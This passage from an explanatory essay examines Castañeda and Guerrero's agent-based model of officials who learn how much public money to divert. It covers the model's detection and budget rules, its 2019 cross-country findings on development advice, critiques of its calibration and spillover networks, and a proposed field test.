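The two officials' probabilities of being caught are 0.40 and 0.20 in the original case, and 0.24 and 0.36 when the school official steals more. They add up to 0.60 both times. Under the formula, the government expects to catch the same number of officials per round however much they steal in total, so if both halved their thefts, neither would be safer. An official becomes safer only by becoming more honest relative to the others.

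The strength of monitoring and of punishment can change too, because both depend on indicators that the government is itself trying to improve:

$$f_{X,t} = \frac{I_{X,t}}{e^{\,1-I_{X,t}}}.$$

The indicator for $f_C$ is the control of corruption, and the indicator for $f_R$ is the rule of law. An indicator of 0.5 gives a value of 0.30, and one of 0.76 gives 0.60. A government that spends money on its anti-corruption agency can therefore raise the chance of detection for every official in the country. But monitoring achieves little without courts, because an official who is caught loses almost nothing if $f_R$ is close to zero.

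### What this gains over a fixed detection rate

An analyst with a conventional model would probably use a single detection rate estimated from past cases. Suppose the true rate for officials like the roads official has been 0.40, and a new policy then leads the school official to divert 0.3. With $f_R = 0.5$, the fixed rate implies that the risk of punishment reduces the roads official's expected benefit by 20 per cent, from 0.60 to 0.48. The true reduction is now only 12 per cent, to 0.53. The analyst will therefore overestimate how much the threat of detection deters theft and underestimate the theft itself. The function gives the right answer under both policies, provided that detection does work this way.

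The fixed rate would also be hard to estimate. Court records show how many officials the government has caught, but as Castañeda and Guerrero point out, nobody observes those who steal without being caught. Forty convictions mean a detection rate of 40 per cent if 100 officials were stealing, but 10 per cent if 400 were. The model calculates the probability of detection inside the simulation, so the rate does not have to be estimated separately.

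The drawback is that the analyst has to choose the right function. If the probability of detection were simply twice the amount stolen, it would also be 0.40 for an official who diverts 0.2, so this function fits the road official's record just as well. But it still gives 0.40 when the school official steals more, whereas the formula of Castañeda and colleagues gives 0.24. The analyst can't tell which function is right using data from years when other officials' thefts barely changed. The analyst would need records from a time when corruption elsewhere in the government rose or fell, or from several regions with different levels of it.

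### How officials learn

Officials in the model don't know the detection formula, the network of spillovers or what their colleagues are doing. They know only what they spent and how well they did in the last two rounds, and they adjust their spending accordingly:

$$C_{i,t} = C_{i,t-1} + \bar{C}_i\,d_{i,t}\,|\Delta F_{i,t}|.$$

$\bar{C}_i$ is the official's average spending over the last two rounds, and $\Delta F_{i,t}$ is the change in benefit between them. The sign $d_{i,t}$ is $+1$ if spending and benefit moved in the same direction and $-1$ if they moved in opposite directions. An official who stole more will steal more again if they ended up better off, and steal less if they ended up worse off. The larger the change in benefit, the larger the change in spending. The official spends nothing if the formula gives a negative figure, and the whole budget if it gives a figure above the budget.

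Suppose that in the round before the one in the table, the road official also had a budget of 0.60 but spent 0.50 on roads and kept 0.10. With the indicator at 0.30, the benefit was 0.40. The official then reduced spending to 0.40. If there was no scandal, the benefit rose to 0.60, so the official will reduce spending again, by $0.20 \times 0.45 = 0.09$, to 0.31. If there was a scandal, the benefit fell to 0.30, and the official will raise spending by $0.10 \times 0.45 = 0.045$, to 0.445.

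Castañeda and colleagues took the direction of the change from research on learning by Bayer and colleagues, and the general idea from Carrella's model of firms that don't know the demand for their product. One attraction of the rule is that it has no parameters to estimate, only starting values. But some assumptions are still fixed. In the rule, officials look back exactly two rounds, and in the benefit function, an increase of 0.1 in an indicator is worth the same to an official as 0.1 of stolen money.

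The rule also determines how much the official spends on roads, and the official steals whatever is left. If the budget grows and nothing else changes, the official steals all of the extra money at first and spends some of it on roads only after further rounds of learning. That may be realistic in some ministries, but in the original road example, officials under the lottery spent half of the extra money on roads from the start.

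### The government's reply

After each round, the central authority revises the budget. It would like to bring all the indicators as close to their targets as it can, but it doesn't know how officials will respond or how the spillovers work, so it can't calculate the best allocation. It follows a rule of thumb instead. Each area gets a propensity

$$q_{i,t} = (1 - \theta_{i,t}f_{R,t})(1 + K_i)(T_i - I_{i,t}).$$

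The propensity is higher when the indicator is further from its target. It is also higher when the area has more outgoing spillovers, which $K_i$ counts, so the government has some idea of which areas matter to others even though it doesn't know the whole network. A scandal lowers the propensity, by more if the courts are strong. The authority then divides its total budget $B$ in proportion:

$$P_{i,t} = B\,\frac{q_{i,t}}{\sum_j q_{j,t}}.$$

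(The preprint of Castañeda and Guerrero's article has $B$ in the denominator. The budgets would then add up to $1/B$, so a government with 0.5 to spend would hand out 2, although another equation in the same article requires the budgets to add up to $B$. Castañeda and colleagues multiply by $B$, as does *Quantifying the Coherence of Development Policy Priorities* (2019), a later application of the model, so the denominator looks like a misprint. The formula above follows them. When $B = 1$, both forms give the same result.)

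In the example, the road indicator is now 0.4 below its target, and roads have one outgoing spillover, so their propensity is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. Schools are 0.2 below target and have no outgoing spillovers, so their propensity is 0.2. Without a scandal, the government gives 80 per cent of the budget to roads and 20 per cent to schools. If it catches the road official, $f_R = 0.5$ halves the propensity for roads to 0.4, and the budget becomes 67 per cent for roads and 33 per cent for schools.

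The table combines this with the road official's learning. In its last row, a government catches the official but doesn't change the budget in response.

| | Next road budget | Spent on roads | Diverted | Share spent on roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scandal | 0.800 | 0.310 | 0.490 | 0.39 |
| Scandal, with a budget cut | 0.667 | 0.445 | 0.222 | 0.67 |
| Scandal, without a budget cut | 0.800 | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.56 |

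The last column shows $s$, the share from the road example, which was 0.67 in the round just finished. It now depends on whether there was a scandal and how the government responded. The same learning rule produces all three values, though no single value would have been right for every row.

### Why the government has to adapt too

In most of the models described so far, the government decides policy and the public responds. Even in Lucas's framework, the government follows a given rule and people adjust to it. Castañeda and Guerrero object that real governments change their policies when they see the results. Ministries, legislatures, advisers and local offices also have some influence over how a plan turns out.

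If so, an evaluator who holds the budget fixed is evaluating a policy that the government won't carry out. Suppose a minister in the example adopts a plan to give roads 80 per cent. After a scandal, roads get 67 per cent and schools get 33 per cent, two thirds more than planned. An evaluator who ignored this change would expect the road official to divert 0.355 in the next round, when the true figure is 0.222. The minister's reaction changes how much the official can steal, the official's behaviour changes the chance of another scandal, and that affects the budget again.

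Rodrik showed that growth regressions can make a good policy look harmful when governments give the most help to the industries in most trouble. A similar problem arises in this model because the central authority deliberately gives more to areas that are far from their targets. Large budgets and poor indicators will therefore often go together, even though every unit spent does some good. Someone who regressed the indicators on the budgets could easily conclude that spending is useless. The simulation includes the allocation rule that produces this pattern, so the pattern need not mislead.

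The government in the model learns only in a limited sense. It reacts to new information but never revises its rule of thumb, however badly the rule performs. A finance minister who noticed that budget cuts only made officials better at hiding their thefts might stop cutting budgets, but the government in the model would keep cutting them. Castañeda and colleagues say that only news about corruption informs this learning. The targets are also set outside the model and never change, so the government can't decide halfway through that it cares less about roads.

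### Procedural rationality

In 1976, the year of Lucas's paper, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon drew a distinction that helps to explain what is unusual about this approach. He called behaviour substantively rational if it is suited to achieving a person's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. An economist can predict substantively rational behaviour from the goals and circumstances alone, but needs to know how people make decisions as well to predict procedurally rational behaviour.

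The two can lead to very different predictions. In the round in the first table, the road official diverted 0.2 and could expect a benefit of 0.48, allowing for the risk of a scandal. An official who knew every number in the model and cared only about that round would have stolen the entire 0.6. The chance of detection would have risen to 51 per cent, but the expected benefit would have been 0.67. An economist who assumed substantive rationality would therefore predict that nothing gets spent on roads. (An official who looked further ahead might steal less, for fear of losing future budgets, but that calculation is much harder.)

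To calculate the optimal amount to steal, the official would have to know the value of $\gamma$, the strength of monitoring and of the courts, and how much the school official was stealing. Castañeda and colleagues argue that spillovers, detection and changing budgets obscure the incentives so much that it is inappropriate to model officials as rational in this sense. They prefer to model officials as following rules of thumb like those researchers find in laboratory experiments. Guerrero and Castañeda make a related point about DSGE models in the 2024 chapter. These models also describe a process that could have generated the data, but they assume equilibrium and deductive rationality, and so leave out most of the steps by which people reach equilibrium.

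The strongest reason to be wary of decision procedures is that many are plausible. Economists who assume optimisation can still disagree about people's goals, but once they settle the goals, the decision usually follows. Without that assumption, they also have to choose a rule. For example, the road official might imitate whichever colleague is doing best. After a scandal, the road official's benefit is 0.30 and the school official's is 0.60, so an imitator would cut diversion to about 0.1, less than half the 0.222 that the learning rule gives. Laboratory experiments can help to choose between the rules, but students playing for small sums may not learn in the same way as officials who risk their careers.

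### What still has to stay the same

Castañeda and Guerrero accept that their method requires the mechanism to be stable, but they consider this a more reasonable assumption than stable parameters. For detection, the model is reliable as long as scandals continue to arise in the way it describes.

That assumption seems fair for a change in how the government divides its budget, because journalists will probably keep finding big thefts more easily than small ones whether the money goes to roads or to schools. It would be a poor assumption for some other policies. If the government closed the newspapers, large thefts might become no easier to detect than small ones. If it began to pay contractors directly by mobile phone, every payment would leave a record, and detection might no longer depend on what other officials were stealing. A learning rule can also change. Officials who risk losing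 half their benefit may try stealing a little more, but they might stop experimenting if the penalty were twenty years in prison.

So the function is structural, in the original sense of the word, for a certain class of policies. That class is wider than the one a fixed detection rate covers, because the function allows for changes in how much everybody steals. Like Lucas's $\theta(\lambda)$, it describes how behaviour changes with the policy rule. Lucas hoped to derive $\theta(\lambda)$ from people's goals and rational expectations, while Castañeda and Guerrero build their function from an account of how people adjust when they can't work out the best thing to do.

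The model also has parameters, $\gamma$ and the spillovers $A_{ji}$, that stay fixed throughout a simulation and that the modeller has to estimate from past data. A policy that put every school within walking distance of its pupils would reduce the benefit schools get from roads, but the learning rules would not account for this.

### How later versions differ

Guerrero and Castañeda have continued to develop the model under the name Policy Priority Inference. In *A Computational Model* (Guerrero and Castañeda 2024), another chapter of their book, officials still learn under uncertainty, but now through reinforcement learning. This means they come to favour actions that have benefited them before. The government still follows a rule of thumb.

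The equation for the indicators has changed more. In a supplement to a 2020 article, Guerrero and Castañeda still describe a model that is guaranteed to reach its goals. They also warn about goals set below an indicator's starting value, because the government's investment would then appear to make things worse. In the current software, according to the documentation for *Policy Priority Inference*, an indicator can fall as well as rise, which is more realistic than a guarantee that every goal will be reached. Spending and spillovers affect the probability of a rise, and separate parameters set the size of a rise and of a fall. Suppose a school indicator rises by 0.02 with probability 0.7 and otherwise falls by 0.01, for an average gain of 0.011 per round. If extra money raises the probability to 0.8, the average gain becomes 0.014, but the indicator may still fall in any given round.

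The new model also has more fixed parameters than the original, although it was designed to depend on them less. The original had one free parameter, $\gamma$, for each country, while the new one has a vector of parameters for rises, another for falls and another for the effect of spending and spillovers. Guerrero and Castañeda argue that these parameters describe long-term constraints, such as bad infrastructure or badly designed programmes, and do not depend on incentives that a change in the budget would alter. They add that this holds only if government programmes keep operating much as they have in the past. A ministry could accept that assumption when deciding whether to move money from one existing programme to another, but hardly when reforming the programmes themselves.

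The claims have also become more modest. In 2019, Castañeda and Guerrero wrote that economists can overcome parameter instability by considering how people learn. The 2024 chapter says that agent-based models are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than macroeconometric ones. It recommends varying the parameters within reasonable limits to see whether the results change, and concedes that parameters describing individuals, such as their attitude to risk, are only relatively stable.

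Guerrero and Castañeda also now say that if a country publishes its spending programme by programme, the modeller can use the actual budgets instead of a rule for how the central authority revises them. Few countries make this easy. *Government Expenditure and Sustainable Development Prioritization* (Guerrero and Castañeda, 2023) explains that spending categories usually don't match the policy areas that the indicators measure, and that the records often cover only a few years. Good records are better evidence of what a government did than any rule of thumb. But they cover only past spending, so an evaluator who wants to know what a new budget will achieve still needs some account of how the government will revise it, for example after a scandal.

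## What did the learning model find, and how far can its findings be trusted?

Development advice from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund has often disappointed. Critics blame the advice, while its defenders say it was sound but governments lacked the discipline to follow it. Castañeda and Guerrero examined this dispute in 2019 with their model of officials who learn how much they can divert. They concluded that discipline helps, but that the adviser's understanding of how the government works matters more.

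### Four kinds of advice

The study covers 117 countries from 2006 to 2016, with 79 indicators for each, ranging from road quality to infant mortality. In each simulation, a country's indicators start at their 2006 values and its government aims for their 2016 values.

The informed adviser in this study uses the model to simulate the country, works out how its government divides the budget on average as it moves towards its targets, and recommends that division. The uninformed adviser recommends a random division.

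A government can follow either kind of advice strictly or loosely. A strict government keeps to the recommended budget in every round, even after it catches an official stealing. A loose one adopts the recommended budget in the first round, then goes back to giving more to areas far from their targets and less to officials it has just caught.

| Advice | First budget | Later budgets | Average amount diverted |
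|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, strict | From the model | The same | Lowest |
| Informed, loose | From the model | Government adjusts them | Second lowest |
| Uninformed, strict | Random | The same | Second highest |
| Uninformed, loose | Random | Government adjusts them | Highest |

Castañeda and Guerrero ran 1,000 simulations for each country and type of advice. For each run, they added up the shares of the budget that officials diverted in every round. If officials divert 20 per cent in each of 100 rounds, the total is 20, so the country has lost 20 rounds' worth of money. The benchmark in the last row of the table represents what governments did in those years.

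Informed advice that governments followed loosely did better than random advice that they followed strictly. This is the main evidence for the claim that understanding matters more than discipline.

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In most countries the results for different types of advice overlapped, most of all where corruption was low. The published chart understates this overlap because it shades only the runs between the 25th and 50th percentiles. In the Netherlands, Sri Lanka, Ecuador and Uganda, many runs with informed advice were no better than typical runs of the benchmark. Castañeda and Guerrero think that luck has lasting effects here. Whether a country settles into a norm of low corruption may depend on the government happening to catch the right official early.

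The reported differences are statistically significant for many countries, but significance means less than usual in a simulation, because researchers can make even a small difference significant by running the model more times. Suppose the amount diverted averages 50 under one type of advice and 49 under another, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. With 1,000 runs of each, the difference is significant. But a real country gets only one run, and when a single run of each is compared, less is diverted under the second type of advice only about 53 per cent of the time.

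The type of advice made little difference in rich countries and much more in poor ones. Castañeda and Guerrero suggest that this is why international organisations, which draw heavily on the experience of rich countries, overlook a policy's context. A simpler explanation is that officials in low-corruption countries already divert less, so no advice can save much.

### Why would ignoring scandals reduce theft?

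The most surprising result is that strict governments lost less money, although they had given up budget cuts as a punishment. In the example of roads and schools, a budget cut after a scandal reduced how much the road official stole next. Yet over whole simulations, even random budgets did better on average when the government left them fixed than when it went on to adjust them.

Castañeda and Guerrero suggest that with fewer punishments there are more scandals, and that these scandals teach officials to steal less. This is hard to reconcile with their own detection formula, in which the expected number of officials caught each round depends only on how well the country monitors corruption. Scandals can therefore become more frequent only if the indicator for control of corruption improves faster under a strict budget. This is possible, but they don't report it.

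The paradox may have another explanation in the model's equations. Suppose an official has a budget of 0.6, spends 0.5 and steals 0.1. After a scandal, the government cuts the budget to 0.3, so the official can spend at most 0.3. When the budget returns to 0.6, the official starts from the last amount spent, 0.3, and steals the other 0.3, apart from any adjustment for experience. This can't happen under a strict budget. If this is the cause, the paradox comes from an assumption that officials forget how much they used to spend, and has little to do with norms of corruption. It would be easy to check by letting simulated officials return to their old spending when their budget recovers.

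The length of the runs may also matter. Officials who divert 25 per cent for 60 rounds produce a total of 15, so they count as less corrupt than officials who divert 20 per cent for 100 rounds, whose total is 20. This is defensible if both runs reach the same targets, because the total then measures how much was diverted in reaching them. But in the algorithm that Castañeda and colleagues published in 2018, a run stops when every indicator has almost stopped moving, and an indicator that receives hardly any money also barely moves. If the 2019 study used the same rule, a run with a badly chosen fixed budget could end early, with some targets unmet and less time for officials to divert money.

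Castañeda and Guerrero don't recommend that governments ignore scandals. They note that the press and the opposition would protest if a government kept funding an office it had caught stealing, and that strict discipline may not be feasible.

### A model that marks its own advice

Unlike any real adviser, the informed adviser knows exactly how the officials learn and which areas help which others, because it uses the same equations as the simulated country.

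The best reply is that the informed advice could have done worse than a random budget, because Castañeda and Guerrero took the average of what the simulated government did anyway instead of searching for the budget that minimised theft. The result is therefore informative about the model. To learn whether it is also informative about real countries, they could base the advice on one model and simulate the country with another, for example one in which officials copy their most successful colleague. If the advice still beat a random budget, it would at least be robust to some mistakes about how officials learn.

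The comparison with random advice is a bigger weakness, because no ministry sets its budget at random. Castañeda and Guerrero defend it by saying that governments often receive separate recommendations from experts on health, education or the economy, each of whom ignores the rest, and that random budgets cover everything such a process could produce. But experts who ignore each other can still know how far each indicator is from its target. In the example of roads and schools, roads start 0.5 below target and schools 0.25 below. An adviser who looked only at these gaps would give roads 67 per cent of the budget and the model's government would give them 80 per cent, while a random division could easily give them 5 per cent. Advice that does better than a random division might not do better than advice based only on the gaps, so the study doesn't show that the World Bank's advice failed for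 lack of a systemic view.

The success of informed advice among loose governments is also odd, because the informed and uninformed versions differ directly only in the first round. After that, a loose government sets its budget from gaps, spillovers and scandals, and ignores its earlier budget. Castañeda and Guerrero say that early scandals discourage theft and that the effect lasts. But a random first budget can also do lasting damage in a simpler way, which any sensible first budget would avoid. If roads get 0.05 at first and 0.8 in the next round, the official still spends only about 0.05 and steals nearly all the rest.

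### Targets and spillovers

The study relies on hindsight, because the simulated governments aim for the values their countries had reached by 2016, which nobody could have known in 2006. These targets may also differ from what governments wanted. If a government tried hard to improve its courts and failed, the indicator barely changed, so the model treats courts as a low priority for that government.

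The 2020 article *Policy Priority Inference*, in which Guerrero and Castañeda applied a newer version of the model to Mexico, answers that past governments' true goals are unknown, apart from vague official statements. The final values at least let researchers calibrate the model, and in forward-looking work a ministry can supply its own goals. This is a good answer for new applications, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the results for 2006 to 2016.

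The evidence for the spillover network is even weaker. The 79 indicators form 3,081 pairs, and each indicator has between 9 and 11 yearly observations. Two unrelated series of 11 random numbers have a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, about 5 per cent of the time, so around 150 pairs would look closely connected by chance. Castañeda and colleagues chose a method that suits short series and filters out weaker connections, and they expected to revise the networks as methods improved.

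*Policy Priority Inference* says no method of estimating such networks is accepted as the best. It uses year-to-year changes, so that two indicators don't look connected merely because both are rising, and it removes links that experts consider false. It also says the links are not causal. A link from roads to schools means only that when schools improve, roads have probably improved too.

In the simulation, spending that improves roads raises the chance that schools will improve. If the link exists only because good governors tend to improve both, spending more on roads will do nothing for schools. Anyone who chose a policy on the basis of that link would repeat the analyst's mistake with the good engineers, using a relationship that is fit for forecasting to predict the effect of an intervention. Guerrero and Castañeda suggest that users vary the links to see how much the results change.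 This would show how serious the problem is, but not which links are causal.

### How well does the model fit?

Castañeda and Guerrero's main defence is that the model had already reproduced real data. Castañeda and colleagues compared the corruption it generated with an indicator for the diversion of public funds that they had left out of the inputs. The model accounted for 94 per cent of the variation between countries.

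This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had adjusted the model to fit that indicator. They tried 20 values for the effectiveness of public spending, $\gamma$, and gave each country the one that brought its simulated corruption closest to the data. They also added up corruption over all rounds, so $\gamma$ directly affects the total. In the roads and schools example, with $\gamma = 0.5$ it takes 11 rounds for each gap to shrink to a tenth of its size. If officials divert 0.3 of the budget each round, the total is 3.3. With $\gamma = 1$ it takes 5 rounds and the total is 1.5, less than half as much, even though officials divert the same share each round.

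Castañeda and colleagues used a statistical method to settle on 20 values of $\gamma$, rather than giving each of the 117 countries its own. They also report that the main patterns survive when every country has the same $\gamma$. One of these patterns is that countries with better indicators have less corruption, with a correlation of −0.85 in the model and −0.84 in the data. They argue that this pattern isn't built in, because the model generates the officials' spending and theft. That is partly true, but the inputs include each country's scores for the rule of law and the control of corruption. When they set the strength of courts and monitoring to 0.5 in every country, the correlation weakened by only about 0.06, but the model then overstated corruption in clean countries and understated it in corrupt ones.

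They also switched off parts of the model. The pattern changed a lot when officials chose their spending at random, so learning seems to contribute to it. But this test only compares the learning rule with no learning at all. Imitating colleagues, as the road official does, might have produced the pattern just as well.

Removing the spillovers hardly changed the pattern, but it changed about four of a country's ten top priorities on average. The network therefore strongly influences the advice, and the comparison with corruption data provides almost no evidence about whether the network is right.

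### Do the rules of learning stay the same?

A follower of Mises could object that by assuming a stable mechanism, Castañeda and Guerrero only move the constancy problem from people's behaviour to the way they learn. People who can learn to steal less can also change how they learn, for instance by hiring an accountant who knows what auditors look for.

A model of how officials learn could still improve on one that assumes they steal a fixed share. It would fail less often if most reforms changed how much officials steal but few changed how they learn, though it would be just as vulnerable if the same reforms changed both. The 2019 study offers no evidence of its own on which is true.

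The modellers also changed the mechanism between versions. In the 2019 study, if monitoring has a strength of 0.6, the risks of detection for all 79 officials add up to 60 per cent, so the average official faces a risk of less than 1 per cent per round. In the 2020 version, monitoring of the same strength gives every official a risk between 23 and 37 per cent. A round may not represent the same thing in both versions, but the risk also depends on theft in a very different way. In the older version, an official who steals ten times as much as a colleague is ten times as likely to be caught, whereas in the newer one the biggest thief is at most about 1.6 times as likely to be caught as the smallest. The two formulas can't both be the stable mechanism, and the indicators alone don't seem to have been enough to choose between them.

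A mechanism may also work in one place and be irrelevant in another. Ivarola (2021), in *How much will be gained and how much will be lost*, argues that policymakers have to assume certain behaviour when they design a policy, without knowing for certain that people will behave that way once it begins. He discusses an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie. A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about their children's diet and provided extra food, and malnutrition fell. A similar project in Bangladesh failed, partly because fathers did the shopping there and mothers-in-law ran the household. Mothers may have learned just as well as in India, but they didn't decide what children ate. Similarly, a model of how officials learn would be little use in a country where a party boss decides how much each ministry hands over.

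Researchers could test the stability of a learning rule much as Estrella and Fuhrer tested the stability of parameters. They would need audit records of how much each official diverted each year before and after a reform, and such records are rare. With them, researchers could fit the rule to the years before the reform and check whether it still described how officials responded to scandals afterwards.

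### What governments have used it for

Governments and public agencies have used the model despite these problems. Guerrero and Castañeda list Mexico, Colombia, Public Health Wales and Britain's Office for National Statistics among those they have worked with. Much of this work concerns the Sustainable Development Goals, targets that United Nations members adopted for 2030. UNDP's *How likely are we to achieve the SDGs at the current pace* (2024) credits the method with strengthening the evidence for planning in Colombia.

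In their 2020 application to Mexico, Guerrero and Castañeda used 141 indicators to examine the government's plan for 2019 to 2024. They estimated that reaching its goals would take more than ten years on average, and that following the approved budget rigidly would take nearly two years longer than following the model's priorities. They also looked for areas where extra money would speed up progress elsewhere. Moving a tenth of the budget to the best 34 areas they could find saved an average of 2.25 months, while choosing areas by their links in the network saved 1.29 months. These savings are small compared with the time needed to reach the goals, and the researchers again used the same model to choose the areas and to estimate the savings.

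The 2019 study suggested that the method could reduce governments' dependence on expert advice. The 2020 article is more cautious and describes the method as a complement to expertise, for use over a few terms of government at most. The method's results are meant to show which areas deserve more priority, without giving exact amounts.

The newest application, *Human Capital Expenditure and Its Effectiveness on Multi-Program Coverage* (Guerrero, Guariso and colleagues, 2026), uses detailed Mexican data from 2016 to 2022 to estimate how many more people government programmes would reach with more money. Coverage is closer to what a ministry controls than a national indicator such as life expectancy, and easier to link to spending. Reviewers at the World Bank reran the code and reproduced the figures. This rules out many calculation errors, but it can't show whether coverage would respond as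 the model predicts.

Some of the published predictions can now be checked. Mexico's 2019–2024 term is over, so researchers could compare its indicators with the plan. But the plan called for the indicators to grow by more than 50 per cent on average, and almost anyone would have predicted a shortfall, even without a pandemic. Guerrero and Castañeda also expect countries to miss their 2030 goals by an average of 8.3 per cent in the West, 18.4 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 41.5 per cent in Africa. These figures would support the model only if they proved more accurate than a simple continuation of past trends.

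### Forecasts from other agent-based models

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for other agent-based models. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a model of the Austrian economy that simulates millions of households and firms, along with banks, the government and foreign trade. Its short-term forecasts were about as good as those of DSGE models and standard statistical models. The Bank of Canada has adapted it for work on monetary policy.

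Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025), in *BeforeIT.jl*, built free software for models of this type and tested a version of it across the European Union. They made forecasts from every quarter between 2010 and 2019 and compared them with those of an autoregression, which predicts a variable only from its own past values. In forecasts a year ahead, the agent-based model was clearly better for investment in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression was often better for output and inflation.

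Competing with standard forecasting methods is an achievement for a simulation with so many interacting parts, and few economists would have expected it ten years earlier. But these were forecasts under existing policies, and as Lucas argued, a model that forecasts well can still be a bad guide to a new policy. The forecasting models also have little in common with Castañeda and Guerrero's beyond the use of simulation. Households and firms in the forecasting models learn by updating simple forecasts of growth and inflation, so even a perfect record would be no evidence of how officials learn to steal.

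### The missing test

Nobody has yet published the learning model's prediction of the effect of a real policy change and then compared it with what happened. Todd and Wolpin could hold out the subsidised villages in Mexico to test their model, but the 2019 study has no equivalent, because no government followed informed advice strictly while a similar one followed random advice loosely.

The paradox about scandals would make a good test, because the model predicts the opposite of what most ministers would expect. Suppose a country has 32 provinces, each with its own budget and auditors. The government chooses 16 by lot and guarantees the budgets of all their offices for three years, whatever the auditors find, although it still prosecutes thieves. The other 16 keep cutting the budgets of offices caught stealing. Before the first payment, the modellers publish their code and the amount of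 theft they expect in each group. Other researchers do the same for two alternative models, one with a fixed rate of theft and one in which officials imitate each other. Independent auditors then measure how much money went missing.

The lottery has to be between provinces, because in the model an official's risk depends on how much colleagues under the same government steal. The audits could also help explain the result. If theft jumps whenever an office gets its old budget back, the paradox probably comes from officials who keep to their reduced spending, not from a change in the norm.

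With only 32 provinces, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 7 percentage points between the two groups if the share stolen typically differs between provinces by 10 points. The experiment would therefore be a fair test only if the model predicted a larger gap, or if several countries took part.
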